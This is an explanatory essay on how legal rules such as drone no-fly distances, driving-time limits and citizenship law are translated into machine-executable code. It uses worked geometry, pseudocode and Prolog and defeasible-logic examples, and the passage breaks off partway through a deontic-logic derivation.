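# Translating Legal Rules into Machine-Executable Code: Interpretation by Developers and by the Algorithm Itself

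## What it means to translate a legal rule for a machine

Legislators write laws in ordinary language for people to read, and computers now apply a good number of them. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) lists building permits, traffic fines and eligibility for social benefits among the matters that public institutions can decide by software. Cars and drones apply traffic and aviation rules while they move. Before a machine can apply any rule, someone or something has to decide what the rule means and express that meaning in a form the machine can process. According to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026), public authorities, service providers and technology vendors usually do this work separately for their own systems, which duplicates effort and produces inconsistent results.

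A legal rule can be translated into a machine's behaviour in two ways, and the International Transport Forum's *Governing Transport in the Algorithmic Age* (2019) gives an example of each. In hand-coding, a developer decides what the rule means and writes that decision as program instructions, as with the rule that a drone should not fly within 1,000 metres of an active runway. In machine interpretation, a trained model (software that has learned from examples) works out what a sign, a situation or a text requires. For example, an algorithm in an automated car detects a stop sign, classifies it and acts on it, so the interpretation happens, in the Forum's phrase, "by the code itself".

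On both routes a third party stands between the policy and its application. The Forum, an intergovernmental think tank for transport, worries that the code may not match the policy (misalignment), that the system may interpret the law imperfectly, and that authorities may lose chances to regulate more lightly. On the third risk, the Forum warns regulators against a "compliance trap", the assumption that every new system must fit existing regulations. John Danaher, an academic who took part in the workshop behind the report, gives an example in *Algorithmic Governance in Transport* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Amsterdam had a system that projected parking rules onto the parking space as a hologram, which the city could reprogram as needs changed. A regulator who insisted on fixed signposts, and on machines that read them, would have lost that flexibility.

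The Forum drew these worries from a two-day workshop, outreach and desk research, and did not measure how often they come true. To address them, it proposes that authorities publish rules in a form machines can use directly.

### Three steps in applying a rule

Applying a rule takes three steps, whether a person or a machine does it: determine what the rule means, establish the facts, and act. A human driver in a 30 mph zone knows what the limit means, checks the speedometer and eases off the accelerator, all within a second or so. When a machine applies the rule, different people and components carry out these steps, sometimes years apart.

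The drone's developer fixes the meaning of the rule long before any flight. To turn the sentence about runways into a distance calculation, the developer must choose where on the runway to measure from and when a runway counts as active. During flight, a positioning sensor estimates the drone's location, and stored data supply the runway's location. The software compares the two and then warns the pilot, stops the drone or turns it back, depending on what the developer chose.

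Establishing facts and reading the law are harder to separate in the car example. In the Forum's simplified account, a camera captures the sign and a trained model assigns a probability that it is a stop sign. If the probability exceeds a certain threshold, the system outputs "stop sign" and the car brakes to a halt. Recognising the sign establishes a fact, that a red octagon stands at the roadside, but it is also a way of reading the law, because the sign is how the highway authority announces the rule for that junction. The model does both at once. In this design, engineers rather than the model decided what a stop sign requires of a driver, by making the output "stop sign" lead to a full stop. They also set the threshold.

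| Step | Drone near a runway | Car at a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fix what the rule says | A developer reads the rule and writes a distance test | A trained model identifies which rule the sign announces; engineers decide what that rule requires |
| Establish the facts | A sensor estimates the drone's position; stored data locate the runway | A camera supplies the image; the same model classifies it |
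| Act | Software warns, stops the drone or turns it back | Control software applies the brakes |

Real systems therefore mix the two routes. The drone depends on a sensor's estimate of the world, and the car runs instructions that people wrote. Even a single rule can be supplied to a vehicle by either route. In a 2018 consultation paper on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission note that some vehicles may read signs while driving, while others may rely on digital maps of the road rules. A car that takes its stop lines from a map does not need to interpret the sign, because whoever made the map has already done so.

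Establishing the facts can involve legal judgement too, even when the rule looks like plain arithmetic. European Union rules limit lorry and coach drivers to nine hours of driving time a day, which can be extended to ten hours at most twice a week. The digital tachograph, the recording device in the cab, cannot directly measure "driving time". Guintchev and colleagues explain that someone has to connect the term to things a device can register, such as speed, motor activity and whether the driver has inserted a card. The regulation defines the term, but courts in Spain, France and Germany have still had to rule in disputes over the drivers' hours rules.

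A human driver facing two conflicting rules can break one, and enforcement practice usually allows for it. The International Transport Forum gives the example of a car that must pull over for an emergency vehicle when the only free space is in front of a fire hydrant, where parking is illegal. If the car cannot go against its programming, someone must decide beforehand which rule to break.

### Rules and standards

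Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards, and the difference matters for coding. A rule in this narrower sense attaches a determinate result to certain triggering facts (Korobkin, 2000, *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*). If the speed limit is 65 mph, for example, a driver who goes faster has broken the law. A standard leaves more open. Britain's Highway Code prohibits driving "without due care and attention", and what that requires depends on the weather, the traffic, whether there are children on the pavement, and many other circumstances.

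*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a court or an official gives a standard its content afterwards, when looking at what somebody did. A hand-coded program needs its content before it runs, so a developer who wants a car to drive with due care must choose following distances, approach speeds and braking points in advance. This turns the standard into detailed rules that no legislature has written or debated. The OECD therefore insists that discretionary and evaluative elements stay visible in encoded law, "rather than being silently converted into deterministic rules". A trained model does not really avoid this problem. It can respond to a situation that no programmer foresaw, but how it drives in that situation also depends on training completed before the journey,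 and nobody can look up what it learned about careful driving in a list of numbers.

The Law Commissions give reasons to doubt that rules are easier to code than standards, because rules also have exceptions. Some are explicit, such as the provision in bus lane orders that lets other vehicles enter for as long as may be necessary to avoid an accident. Many are implicit and depend on drivers' common sense and police discretion. For example, British police guidance treats a fixed penalty as appropriate only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, which means 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. A developer coding a 30 mph limit therefore has to decide whether to write 30 or 35. The Commissions consulted on a version of this question because stakeholders disagreed and the Commissions themselves had reached no view.

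### Open texture

Even a rule with no numbers and no exceptions can leave its reader in doubt. The standard example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with it, and that around this core lies a "penumbra" of debatable cases. These cases share some features with the standard case and lack others, and human invention keeps producing more of them. Legal writers call this property of ordinary words open texture.

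Transport law contains many terms with unclear boundaries. According to the International Transport Forum, Germany and Austria ban drones from flying over "densely built-up areas", although no definition or detailed map of such areas exists. A city centre clearly counts, but a village with a dozen houses around a church may or may not. The Law Commissions give an example from the Highway Code, which bars drivers from overtaking the vehicle nearest a pedestrian crossing when it has stopped to give way to pedestrians. A bus that has broken down on the crossing has certainly stopped, but perhaps not in the sense relevant to the rule.

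Hart's next point, that facts do not arrive "neatly labeled, creased, and folded", bears directly on machines. A toy car does not come labeled as a vehicle for the purposes of the rule, so someone must take responsibility for deciding whether the word covers the case. Logic cannot make that decision, because it applies only once the case has a label. In Hart's view, a sound decision in the penumbra rests on some concept of what the law ought to be.

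A conventional program has no penumbra, because it does one definite thing with any given input. Grimmelmann (2023), in *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs*, describes this with a distinction from legal theory. Interpretation finds the linguistic meaning of a text, and construction turns that meaning into legal effects, filling gaps where the text doesn't settle the question. On the simplest view of software, a program's meaning is whatever it does when it runs, which leaves no gaps to fill. So if the legal text had gaps, somebody filled them during translation. In hand-coding, the developer filled them, perhaps without noticing. In machine interpretation, they were filled through the choice of training examples and labels, and it may be difficult to name anyone who took the responsibility that Hart had in mind.

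Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, thought that a rule's application could be uncertain even in the core of a word's meaning, not only in the penumbra. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

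This dispute has practical consequences for developers. If Hart is right, they can safely code the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to a person. If Fuller is right, the clear cases need watching as well, because the truck on its pedestal would satisfy almost any coded definition of "vehicle", so the program would not refer it to anyone. The vast majority of ordinary traffic falls within Hart's clear cases, so a system can perform well for a very long time before a case like the truck arises.

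### Machine-readable and machine-executable rules

A machine-readable rule is one published in a structured format that software can parse. Examples include a map file of no-fly zones and legislation in XML, a format that marks up each section and cross-reference. Britain and New Zealand have committed to publishing legislation in XML. A PDF of a statute may not qualify, because software may be unable to extract even the text reliably.

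A machine-executable rule goes further because a computer can apply it to facts and return a result. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), uses the term "machine-consumable" for much the same thing and gives the eligibility criteria for a benefit as an example. The European driving-time limit would be machine-executable as a function that takes a list of a driver's daily hours for one week. The function would return "true" if no day exceeds ten hours and no more than two days exceed nine, and "false" otherwise.

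The two formats leave different amounts of interpreting to the developer. A map of no-fly zones settles where the boundary runs, which would help greatly with "densely built-up areas", but the developer still has to decide what the drone does when it gets there and whether any exceptions apply. An executable rule contains the conditions and the consequence, so whoever wrote it has already decided what it means. Neither format establishes the facts. The driving-time function's result is only as accurate as the hours it receives from the tachograph. The International Transport Forum observed in 2019 that efforts to create machine-executable law were rarer than efforts to make law machine-readable.

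### Misinterpretation and misalignment

A machine can misinterpret the law by applying a meaning the law does not have. The Law Commissions imagine an engineer and a lawyer discussing Hart's ban on vehicles in a park. The engineer asks for a definition of "vehicle", and the lawyer suggests any wheeled conveyance used to transport a person. The engineer concludes that pushchairs are banned. The lawyer disagrees, since parks generally allow pushchairs and a rule meant to exclude them would have mentioned them. Software built on the lawyer's definition would turn away parents with pushchairs, which the rule does not ban.

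Misalignment means that the machine's behaviour departs from the purpose of the rule, even if it fits the words. Suppose a child runs out in front of an automated car, too close for it to stop in time, and the pavement beside the car appears empty. In England, the Highways Act 1835 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, with no explicit exception for emergencies. A car programmed to treat that prohibition as absolute would stay on the road and hit the child. The Commissions say that for a human driver, avoiding the child comes first. No prosecutor would bring a case under the 1835 Act, and failing to swerve could itself amount to careless or dangerous driving.

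Some developers disagreed, telling the Commissions that an automated car should never swerve if that meant breaking a road rule, and that braking would discharge their duty. One stakeholder compared the car to a tram, which nobody expects to leave its rails. The objection is serious because a swerving car may hit pedestrians its sensors have missed. The Commissions nonetheless saw strong arguments for swerving. They also cited a United Nations resolution under which automated vehicles should try to tolerate other road users' errors safely, which suggests that following the rules to the letter may not be enough.

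The same line of code can have either fault, depending on which Act it implements. Driving on a footpath is also an offence under the Road Traffic Act 1988, but that Act has a written exception for saving life, so a developer who codes the prohibition as absolute has misinterpreted it. The same code would follow the words of the 1835 Act exactly and be merely misaligned.

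## How a developer codes a drone no-fly distance

To code the rule that a drone should not fly within 1,000 metres of an active runway, a developer might start with one line: if the runway is active and the drone is less than 1,000 metres away, stop the drone. The developer also has to decide where on the runway to measure from, how to measure distance, when the runway counts as active, which exceptions to include and what "stop" involves. The rule's wording settles almost none of these choices, and each one changes where drones can fly.

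### What counts as the runway

Suppose the developer's database stores each runway as a single point, its midpoint, and the code draws a 1,000-metre circle around it. On a 3,000-metre runway, the circle stops 500 metres short of each end. The program would therefore report no breach if a drone hovered over where aircraft touch down.

A 2,500-metre circle would protect the runway's ends, but it would also close land up to 2,500 metres to either side, where the rule requires only 1,000. The circle covers about 19.6 square kilometres, while the area within 1,000 metres of the runway, a rectangle with rounded ends, covers about 9.1.

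To get the right shape, the developer stores the runway as a line between its two ends, A and B, and measures from the drone's position P to the nearest point on that line:

t = ((P − A) · (B − A)) / |B − A|², limited to the range 0 to 1

d = |P − (A + t(B − A))|

Here t is the position of the nearest point along the runway, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other. Without the limit on t, the code would treat the runway as endless. If the ends are at (0, 0) and (3000, 0) and the drone is at (3600, 700), all in metres, the first formula gives 1.2. The code reduces this to 1, so it measures to the runway's end and gets √(600² + 700²), or about 922 metres. The drone is within the no-fly distance, although it is more than 2,200 metres from the runway's midpoint.

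If the code represents a runway as a line along its centre, it leaves out the runway's width. On a runway 60 metres wide, measuring the no-fly distance from the centreline instead of the edge lets the drone come 30 metres closer to the tarmac.

### When a runway is active

"Active" could mean that nobody has abandoned the runway, that the airport is open, that controllers are using the runway today, or that an aircraft is landing on it now. A map is enough to rule out abandoned runways. Checking opening hours requires a timetable that someone keeps current, and an ambulance flight may still land outside those hours. The drone needs a live data link to find out which runway controllers are using.

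The data link can fail, so the code also needs a default for when it can't tell whether a runway is active. Treating the runway as active bars some lawful flights, while treating it as inactive may let a drone into the path of an aircraft. The simplest code ignores the word "active" and bars drones from flying near any runway on the map at any time, which is safe but stricter than the written rule.

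### Ground distance and straight-line distance

In ordinary English, "distance from the runway" can mean the distance along the ground or the straight-line distance through the air. A drone 995 metres from the runway along the ground and 120 metres up is inside the limit by the first measure. By the second, it is √(995² + 120²), or about 1,002 metres, away and therefore outside the limit.

The difference hardly matters for low flights. At a height of 120 metres, the straight-line test lets a drone come only about 7 metres closer than the ground test does. But the straight-line test would also allow a drone to fly 1,001 metres directly above the runway, which is absurd. The ground test bars drones from the air over the runway at any height, which may be more than the authority wanted. A developer who wants to avoid both results must add a ceiling that the sentence does not contain.

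### Acting before the limit

A program that waits until exactly 1,000 metres to react is too late, because the drone is still moving and its position is an estimate. Suppose the position may be wrong by 5 metres and the map by 10. The drone flies straight at the runway at 15 metres per second, the system takes one second to respond, and the drone can then brake at 3 metres per second squared.

In the worst case the two errors add up, and the drone is 15 metres closer than the code has calculated. During the delay it covers speed times time, another 15 metres. Braking from speed v at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the stopping distance is v²/2a, or 225/6 = 37.5 metres. The distance at which the code must act is therefore:

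D = limit + position error + map error + v × delay + v²/2a

D = 1,000 + 5 + 10 + 15 + 37.5 = 1,067.5 metres

If the code had acted only at a reading of 1,000 metres, the drone could have stopped 67.5 metres inside the limit. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 30 metres per second the code must act at 1,195 metres.

A fixed fence at 1,067.5 metres encloses about 9% more area than the rule does, which keeps drones out of a ring where flying is lawful. A better program calculates the margin using only the drone's speed towards the runway. A drone flying parallel to the runway then needs just the 15 metres for errors. If an error figure such as "5 metres" describes most readings rather than the worst one, the drone will occasionally cross the limit despite the margin. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so its developer has to replace the braking term with the room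 the drone needs to turn.

### Exceptions and the action at the boundary

The sentence has no exceptions, but an airport may want to inspect its runway with a drone, and air traffic controllers may let other drones in. To allow these flights, the code needs proof of permission. A pilot could easily abuse a tick box, and a digital approval works only if the authority issues it in a form the drone can check.

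The right action depends on where the drone is. Refusing take-off is safe because the drone is still on the ground. Stopping in mid-air works for a drone approaching the no-fly zone from outside. If the drone is already inside, perhaps because the runway has just become active, stopping would keep it in the zone it should leave. Landing would take it out of an aircraft's path but might put it on a motorway. A warning leaves the choice of action to the pilot.

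One possible version, with `speed` as the speed towards the runway, is:

```
errors   = 5 + 10                        # position and map, metres
stopping = speed * 1 + speed**2 / (2 * 3)
d        = ground_distance(drone, runway)

if not runway.active or permitted(flight):
    allow()
elif on_ground and d <= 1000 + errors:
    refuse_takeoff()
elif d <= 1000:
    leave_by_shortest_route()
elif d <= 1000 + errors + stopping:
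    block_further_approach()
else:
    allow()
```

The arithmetic takes up most of the lines, but `runway.active` and `permitted(flight)` stand for most of the legal work.

### What current airport rules settle

Governments have settled some of these choices in writing. *Legal basis for the use of drones in Germany*, a page on the government's drone platform, dipul, sets out section 21h of the German air traffic order. The section covers the area over an airport and within a lateral distance of 1,000 metres from its boundary. It also covers a band of less than 1,000 metres on either side of every runway centreline, extended by 5 kilometres in both directions. Around smaller aerodromes, the distance is 1,500 metres from the boundary. The word "lateral" rules out the straight-line measurement, and the text does not use the word "active", which a developer would have to interpret.

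The developer still has to make some choices. GISMA's *General regulations*, a page of course notes, treats the airport's fence as its boundary, which is sensible but is still an interpretation. If the developer applies the line formula above to the extended centreline, the code will add a rounded cap that extends the no-fly zone by up to a kilometre at each end. The developer can also miss exceptions. According to Munich Airport's *Drones*, flying drones at the airport and in its immediate vicinity is generally prohibited, and a developer might code that as a flat ban. But Section 21h allows flights near airports in the "specific" category, which covers riskier flights that generally need an authority's approval.

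Britain draws a flight restriction zone around each "protected aerodrome", which *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (2016) defines to include certified, government and nationally licensed aerodromes. In most cases the zone joins three shapes:

- the aerodrome traffic zone
- a strip 1 kilometre wide (1.5 at Heathrow) that runs 5 kilometres out from each runway threshold
- any other land within 1 kilometre of the aerodrome boundary.

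The aerodrome traffic zone is also a circle around the midpoint of the longest runway, the shape that failed in the example above. But its radius can be 2½ nautical miles (4,630 metres), according to *The Air Navigation Order 2016* (vLex, 2016). A circle that size reaches well past both ends of a 3,000-metre runway.

British guidance also settles when a zone is "active". The British Model Flying Association quotes the regulator's statement that the zone "is active at all times" and covers small unmanned aircraft of any mass, even toys. The association remarked that in theory this would include paper aeroplanes. *The 2020 amendment to the Air Navigation Order 2016* (2020), guidance from the Civil Aviation Authority, describes a later extension of the limits to heavier drones, apart from those subject to certification. Conventus Law's *Flight restriction zones, protected spaceports and 'prohibited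 places'* lists amendments in 2019, 2020 and 2021 to provisions that took effect in July 2018, so code written for the first version would have needed checking every year.

The European Union does not set a no-fly distance around airports. Implementing Regulation 2019/947 leaves member states to designate geographical zones, and the German order's table of contents on the legal portal juris links section 21h to that regulation.

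The United States does not use a fixed distance either. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones, a pilot needs authorisation to enter the controlled airspace around an airport. Software can check the drone's position against a map of that airspace. Part 107 also forbids flying in a way that interferes with traffic at any airport. This prohibition is a standard, and no map shows where interference begins.

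| Choice | Germany | United Kingdom | United States (Part 107) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured from | Airport boundary and extended runway centrelines | Runway midpoint, runway thresholds and aerodrome boundary | Edge of controlled airspace |
| When it applies | No time limit in the text | At all times | While the airspace is controlled |
| Way in | Approval in the "specific" category | Permission from air traffic control or the aerodrome | FAA authorisation, often automated |
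| Warn or block | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

These differences change which flights are allowed. The sentence about 1,000 metres would allow a drone to fly 4,000 metres beyond the end of a 3,000-metre runway and 700 metres to one side. The German rule would restrict that flight because it is within 1,000 metres of the extended centreline. The drone would be outside the usual British strip, which reaches only 500 metres to either side, but inside Heathrow's wider strip.

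American rules may soon require more of the software. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones must stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the FAA grants a waiver. A proposed Part 108 would make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 but missed a February 2026 deadline, set by executive order, for the final rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over whether drones or crewed aircraft should give way. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026, with a statutory deadline of 7 December.

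Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, except when arriving at or departing from an airport. A developer would therefore have to write a test for "arriving" that works without a signal from the aircraft.

### "Densely built-up areas"

With runways, the developer at least knows what to measure. The International Transport Forum's other drone example is the ban in Germany and Austria on flying over "densely built-up areas". A program could count buildings per hectare, residents per square kilometre or the share of ground under roofs, but the phrase does not specify which of these to use, over what area, or where "dense" begins.

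The size of the area alone can reverse the answer. If a dozen houses fill a single hectare with fields all around, the density over that hectare is 12 houses per hectare, much like a suburb. Over the surrounding square kilometre, it is 0.12 houses per hectare, practically open country. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on the purpose of the ban. The hectare under the drone matters most if the ban protects people from falling drones, but the wider area may be the better measure if the ban is meant to keep noise away from towns.

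Section 21h of Germany's current rules, which replaced an earlier provision in 2021, has no category for densely built-up areas. The nearest is "residential property", for which the developer has to identify individual plots of land. Plots are easier to map, although someone still has to classify a farmhouse or a flat above a shop.

Much of the difficulty is now in the exceptions. A drone may fly over a home if the owner or another authorised user consents, or if it weighs no more than 0.25 kilograms and cannot record or transmit images, sound or third parties' radio signals. Otherwise it must stay at least 100 metres up and not fly between 22:00 and 6:00, which is simple to test. But dipul also lists conditions that no sensor can check: the flight must serve a "legitimate operational purpose", other land must be unsuitable, and the operator must have no reasonable way to obtain consent.

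*Geografische Gebiete § 21h LuftVO*, a 2025 position paper from the industry association UAV DACH, argues that the consent requirement makes drone flights below 100 metres in cities practically impossible. The paper counts about 200,000 geographical zones in Germany, which in theory reach up into space. The order generally describes these zones in words, with a digital map that has no legal force, and the association complains that this makes them hard to interpret and to build into drones. The association has a commercial interest in fewer restrictions, but the government platform acknowledges part of the problem with maps. The order also covers accident scenes, and the platform's map cannot show them all because nobody knows in advance where they will be.

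Austria has changed its rules too, and the version in force since May 2025 has a heading for geographical drone zones (Aeroclub's *LVR 2014* (2014)). Such zones let an authority draw an area on a map, so the authority, rather than the developer, has to define "densely built-up". The American Part 108 proposal sorts land into classes by population density. Regulators would set the thresholds in advance, so a drone could look up the class.

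### DJI's change from blocking to warning

None of the airport rules above specifies whether a drone should warn its pilot or refuse to fly. The Chinese manufacturer DJI has tried both. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights over Airports* gives an estimate that DJI controls 90% of the global consumer drone market, so its choice affects most hobby pilots.

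DJI voluntarily introduced geofences in 2013. According to Fortune (2015), the drone compared its satellite position with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user through an app and would not fly into restricted airspace. Users with verified accounts could unlock some places themselves. The strictest zones needed manual approval from DJI, according to *No Fly Zones / Restricted Areas*, a help page for DroneDeploy's flight app.

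The company then withdrew the blocks region by region. According to DJI (2025), it did so in January 2024 in the United Kingdom and several EU countries, including Germany and France, and on 13 January 2025 in the United States. The rest of the EU followed that month. On 17 November 2025, DJI began turning all remaining no-fly zones worldwide into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the app alerts pilots but lets them continue. It planned to close the unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

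DJI's main reason for the change was that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible and had not required geofencing in over a decade. It also described practical faults in the old system. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport and still have to wait for DJI staff to unlock the drone, which was a serious problem for emergency services. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match FAA data. In both cases the code was a misinterpretation of the rule because it blocked flights that the law allowed.

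Critics answered that the blocks had prevented accidents. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted* (2025) reports that Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote of "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. DJI said the earlier change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures. It also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate and helps the authorities find a pilot afterwards. Engadget notes that pilots can switch this off on drones under 250 grams, and that one such drone had just damaged a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. That collision came days before the American change, so it shows the harm a light drone can do but not the effect of removing the blocks. Hunterbrook also warned that hundreds of sensitive sites might now need their own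 counter-drone systems.

DJI also maintained that the system had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from taking off. A warning lets pilots use permissions that the software has no record of, but a careless pilot can ignore it.

### Building the rule into the flight software

A geofence is usually added to a flight plan that was made without it, so the drone turns back when it reaches the boundary. In *A Compiler Framework for Proactive UAV Regulation Enforcement*, Tang, Burns and colleagues propose applying the rule earlier. Their system, THEMIS, is a compiler, a program that turns what people write into software a machine can run. It produces flight software only when it has a regulation to build in.

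THEMIS divides the work among three people. A regulator writes a structured file that sets a maximum altitude, a maximum speed, and prohibited areas, which are polygons defined by their corners. An operator writes the flight plan as a series of waypoints. A researcher can supply better algorithms for steering or detecting people. The compiler combines their contributions into an autopilot.

That autopilot widens each prohibited area by a safety band, finds which corners and waypoints it can connect without crossing a widened area, and picks the shortest route. It starts adjusting altitude and speed well before they reach their limits. Tang and colleagues reject a simple check at the limit because momentum carries the drone past it, which is also the reason for the 67.5 metres above.

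When several regulations apply, THEMIS avoids every area that any of them prohibits and uses the lowest altitude and speed limits. A national park can therefore add to the FAA's rules, and an operator cannot loosen them by accident. The drawback is that combining rules can only make them stricter. The American ban on flying in prohibited areas exempts pilots who have permission from the controlling agency, but THEMIS's sample file has no entry for permission.

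The tests took place in simulation. The autopilot flew round three prohibited areas in its way and still completed the mission, without the operator having to change the flight plan. In another test it avoided one stationary and one moving person. It found the moving person by counting orange pixels in the camera image, which works in a simulator but would miss anyone not wearing orange. When a flight plan included circling at 600 metres, the autopilot stopped climbing in time to stay within the altitude limit.

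Tang and colleagues describe the resulting code as "guaranteed to comply with the regulations it compiles against". The guarantee covers only the regulator's file, which may differ from the law. If the file drew a 1,000-metre circle around a runway's midpoint, THEMIS would route drones over both runway ends. The sample file, labelled "FAA", matches the law on altitude, with a limit of 121.92 metres (400 feet), but not on speed. Its speed limit is 5, presumably in metres per second, whereas the FAA's is 87 knots, or about 45 metres per second.

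## Formal languages for rules, exceptions and duties

The drone program above is a list of if-then branches, and the computer takes the first one whose condition holds, so the order of the branches has legal consequences. A permission overrides the no-fly distance only because the program tests for permission first. If a programmer moved that test to the end, permissions would stop working. Getting the order right is manageable with five branches, but it is harder with a statute, where an exception may sit dozens of sections away from its rule or in a different Act.

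Two other features of law fit badly into such a list. First, the law often specifies what people must do after breaking a rule. The drone program sends a drone out of the no-fly zone, but it cannot distinguish a drone that flew in unlawfully from one that was already there when the runway became active. Second, duties extend over time. Whether a car may cross a stop line depends on what it did a few seconds earlier, but the program uses only the latest readings.

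### Logic programming and the British Nationality Act

A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, used this method to encode the 1981 Act that defines British citizenship. Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or settled in the country. A simplified version in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, is:

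```
acquires(X, T, s1_1) :-
    born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, T), after_commencement(T),
    parent(Z, X), ( citizen(Z, T) ; settled(Z, T) ).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a semicolon means "or". Capital letters stand for any person or date.

Prolog works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter, born in Britain on 3 May 1983, is a citizen, the program checks whether his father William was one on that date. William was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1) to apply, so the program tries section 11. That section gave citizenship to people who, just before the Act took effect, held an older form of it and had the right to live in Britain. If William qualifies, so does Peter, and the program can list every rule and fact that led to the answer.

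Section 11(1) has an exception in section 11(2), which the program handles with one more condition:

```
acquires(X, T, s11_1) :-
    commencement(T), had_old_citizenship(X), had_right_of_abode(X),
    not(prevented_by_s11_2(X)).
```

Here `not` succeeds when every attempt to prove the condition fails, a rule logicians call negation as failure. If the program cannot prove that section 11(2) excludes William, it treats him as not excluded. This works well for exceptions as long as the program contains all the relevant law and facts.

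The same method gave the wrong answer for abandoned babies. Section 1(2) treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program fails to find a qualifying parent and infers that the baby does not have one. It then treats this inference as proof of the contrary and denies citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result. Sergot and colleagues avoided the problem by having the program ask the user about the parents' status only once both parents were known.

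They also noticed a gap in the Act. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the reason for treating the child as a citizen disappears, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing the citizenship.

Later sections repeatedly required changes to earlier code. Section 47 makes a child legitimate if the parents marry after the birth, and a man counts as the father only of his legitimate children. Parenthood therefore depends on the date, so every rule that used the word "parent" had to change. Provisions about what would have happened, such as one covering a person who would have become a citizen "but for his having died", required separate sets of rules for the living and the dead. When a rule used a vague term, the program could give a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

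Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The full encoding had about 500 rules. By December 1983 about 150 of them, covering the acquisition of citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team tested the program on only a limited number of real and invented people and never meant it for official use.

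### Defeasible deontic logic and the solid line

In the Prolog version, section 11(1) needs a slot for its exception. If Parliament later creates an exception where the coder left no slot, the coder has to rewrite the rule. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) traces the difficulty to classical logic, in which new information can never undo a conclusion. Many legal conclusions hold only until someone establishes an exception. Prolog also lacks a built-in way to distinguish what people must do from what they actually do.

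Defeasible deontic logic can express both exceptions and duties. "Defeasible" means that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one, and "deontic" refers to duties and permissions. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) used this logic in an experiment on Australian copyright law and describe its notation in *Encoding legislation*. The operators [O], [P], [F] and [E] mark obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions. A strict rule (→) always holds, whereas a defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something defeats it. A third type, the defeater (⇝), can block a conclusion without establishing the opposite one.

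Take a rule that drivers must not cross a solid white line, with an exception for passing an obstruction when the road ahead is clear. A developer could encode it like this:

```
r1:  solid_line                           ⇒ [F] cross
r2:  solid_line, obstruction, clear_road  ⇒ [P] cross
r2 > r1
```

The last line gives r2 priority over r1. The results are:

| Facts | Rules whose conditions hold | Result |
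|---|---|---|
| Solid line, no obstruction | r1 | Crossing forbidden |
| Solid line, obstruction, oncoming traffic | r1 | Crossing forbidden |
| Solid line, obstruction, clear road | r1 and r2 | Crossing permitted, because r2 outranks r1 |

Without the priority, both rules would apply in the third case and neither would defeat the other, so the logic would establish neither the prohibition nor the permission. The developer would then have to decide what the car does when the encoded rules produce no answer.

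Developers can add new exceptions without changing old rules. If a police officer can order drivers to stay behind the obstruction, the developer adds a third rule that forbids crossing and ranks it above r2. But the logic does not define what counts as an obstruction. A fallen tree does, but it is less clear whether a bus at a stop or a queue at a red light does. If the software classifies the queue as an obstruction, it will validly derive that the car may cross, and the car will overtake the queue on the wrong side of the road.

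### Duties that arise after a breach

Some duties apply only to people who have already broken a rule. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) adapts a standard example that Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot used in 1996. A cottage must not have a fence or a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. The question is what an owner with a dog must do.

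Wiles works in input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000. It writes a legal norm as a pair (a, b), meaning that in situation a, b ought to be the case. The pair as a whole is neither true nor false. This avoids an old problem for logicians, since a command such as "close the door" cannot be true or false either. With d for a dog, f for a fence, w for a warning sign and ⊤ for "in any situation", the two regulations are:

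(⊤, ¬(f ∨ d))

(d, f ∧ w)

Three reasonable-looking steps lead from these to an absurd result:

1. A norm that holds in any situation also holds in a more specific one, so the first pair gives (d, ¬(f ∨ d)).
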